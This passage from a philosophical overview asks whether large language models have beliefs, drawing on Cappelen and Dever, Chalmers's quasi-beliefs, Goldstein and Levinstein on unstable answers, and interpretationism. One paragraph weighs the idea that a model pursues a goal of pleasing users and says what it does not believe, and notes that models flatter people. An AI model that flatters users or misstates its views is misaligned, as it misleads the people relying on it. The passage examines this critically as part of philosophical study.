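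Cappelen and Dever also reject the charge that LLMs have only derived intentionality. A person, Alex, can think that quarks come in three colours only because she learned the words from other people, and evolution gave her perceptions their content. If such outside origins don't prevent Alex from having beliefs, they don't prevent ChatGPT from having them. Dennett used much the same comparison to argue that people have no original meaning, whereas Cappelen and Dever use it to argue that the case for LLMs is as strong as the case for us. The comparison alone doesn't show that ChatGPT has beliefs, however. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical views contain built-in assumptions about human beings.

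### Quasi-beliefs

David Chalmers introduced the term *quasi-belief* so that people can discuss what an LLM seems to believe without first settling whether it really believes anything. A system quasi-believes that it is raining if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it is raining. Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretationists define belief itself in the same way. Chalmers, however, only stipulates what his term means and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Congdon suggests, for example, that Claude seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare matters. Searle could have accepted this claim without accepting that Claude believes anything.

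We still have to decide what has the quasi-beliefs. A company may run one model on thousands of machines, and a single conversation may pass between several models. According to *Selfridge Lecture*, Lehigh University's announcement of a talk by Chalmers, he thinks we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than talking to a model or a piece of hardware. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, whose characters have separate memories at work and at home.

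### Which of its answers does it believe?

An LLM's answers can change with small changes in wording, and even leading models have answered "Yes" to two opposite questions. The right instructions will also make a model write in the style of a shy teenager or a pirate. No single set of beliefs and desires fits all of a model's answers. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have beliefs and desires.

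Goldstein and Levinstein also find evidence on the other side. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the second role. Coding agents now write a plan, follow it, run tests and revise it when something fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and intentions. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and many start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that LLMs represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions.

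They suggest two replies to the problem of instability. The first is that each session produces a separate agent. The agent that plays chess with you on Tuesday wants to win and has no interest in the poem that Monday's agent wrote. This fits well with Chalmers's view of whom we are talking to, and it explains differences between conversations. But software picks each token partly at random, so a model may give opposite answers to the same question when you rerun a conversation from the same point. It is then doubtful that the agent had a belief on the matter before it answered.

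The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that what it says differs from what it believes. If so, its answers should vary with what users seem to want. Some do, as when a model flatters people. But GPT-5.2 also did worse on puzzles when researchers replaced digits with arbitrary symbols, and a goal of pleasing users doesn't explain those errors, because wrong answers don't please them. If we called every such failure a lie, no behaviour could count against the theory.

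Researchers might hope to find stable beliefs inside the network even if its answers vary. Millière and Buckner report that Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for counting an inner state as a belief: it should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other states, be readable in the same way across topics, and guide what the model says. Existing methods don't meet these conditions. Probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, so they had probably learned some other feature that usually accompanies truth.

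The best response for an interpretationist is to ascribe beliefs topic by topic, as we do with people, whose answers can also depend on wording. In an experiment published in 1941, far more Americans said that their country should not "allow" speeches against democracy than said that it should "forbid" them. We conclude that many people had no settled opinion about such speeches, not that they had no beliefs. If an LLM says that Austin is the capital of Texas in every wording and language we try, and relies on this when it plans a trip, its occasional contradictions about other topics give us little reason to deny that it believes this. Nor does what it says when playing a pirate, since actors can play a role without changing their own beliefs. On topics where its answers change with every rewording, the interpretationist can say that it has no belief.

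### How much behaviour is enough?

If interpretationism is right, correct outputs can show that a system understands, but only as parts of a large pattern. A model that answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of Texas may understand American geography, may have memorised a list of capitals, or may have guessed. Suppose it also corrects questions that put Dallas in the wrong state, describes what would change if Texas moved its capital, and continues to do both when users rephrase their questions or argue with it. Understanding then explains far more of its behaviour than memorisation or guessing does. An interpretationist then sees no further question about whether the model *really* understands, or whether "Austin" is about the city for the model itself.

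DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that this view ascribes mental states to AI systems too freely. Block's lookup machine illustrates the objection, since its conversation is rich and stable enough for the view to count it as having a mind. Some philosophers would accept that result. Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that a system with inputs and outputs organised like a human brain's would have a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever went on inside it. Most people find that hard to believe of a list of stored conversations, but an interpretationist can exclude the list only by adding a condition on what happens inside the machine, which concedes Block's point that internal processing matters.
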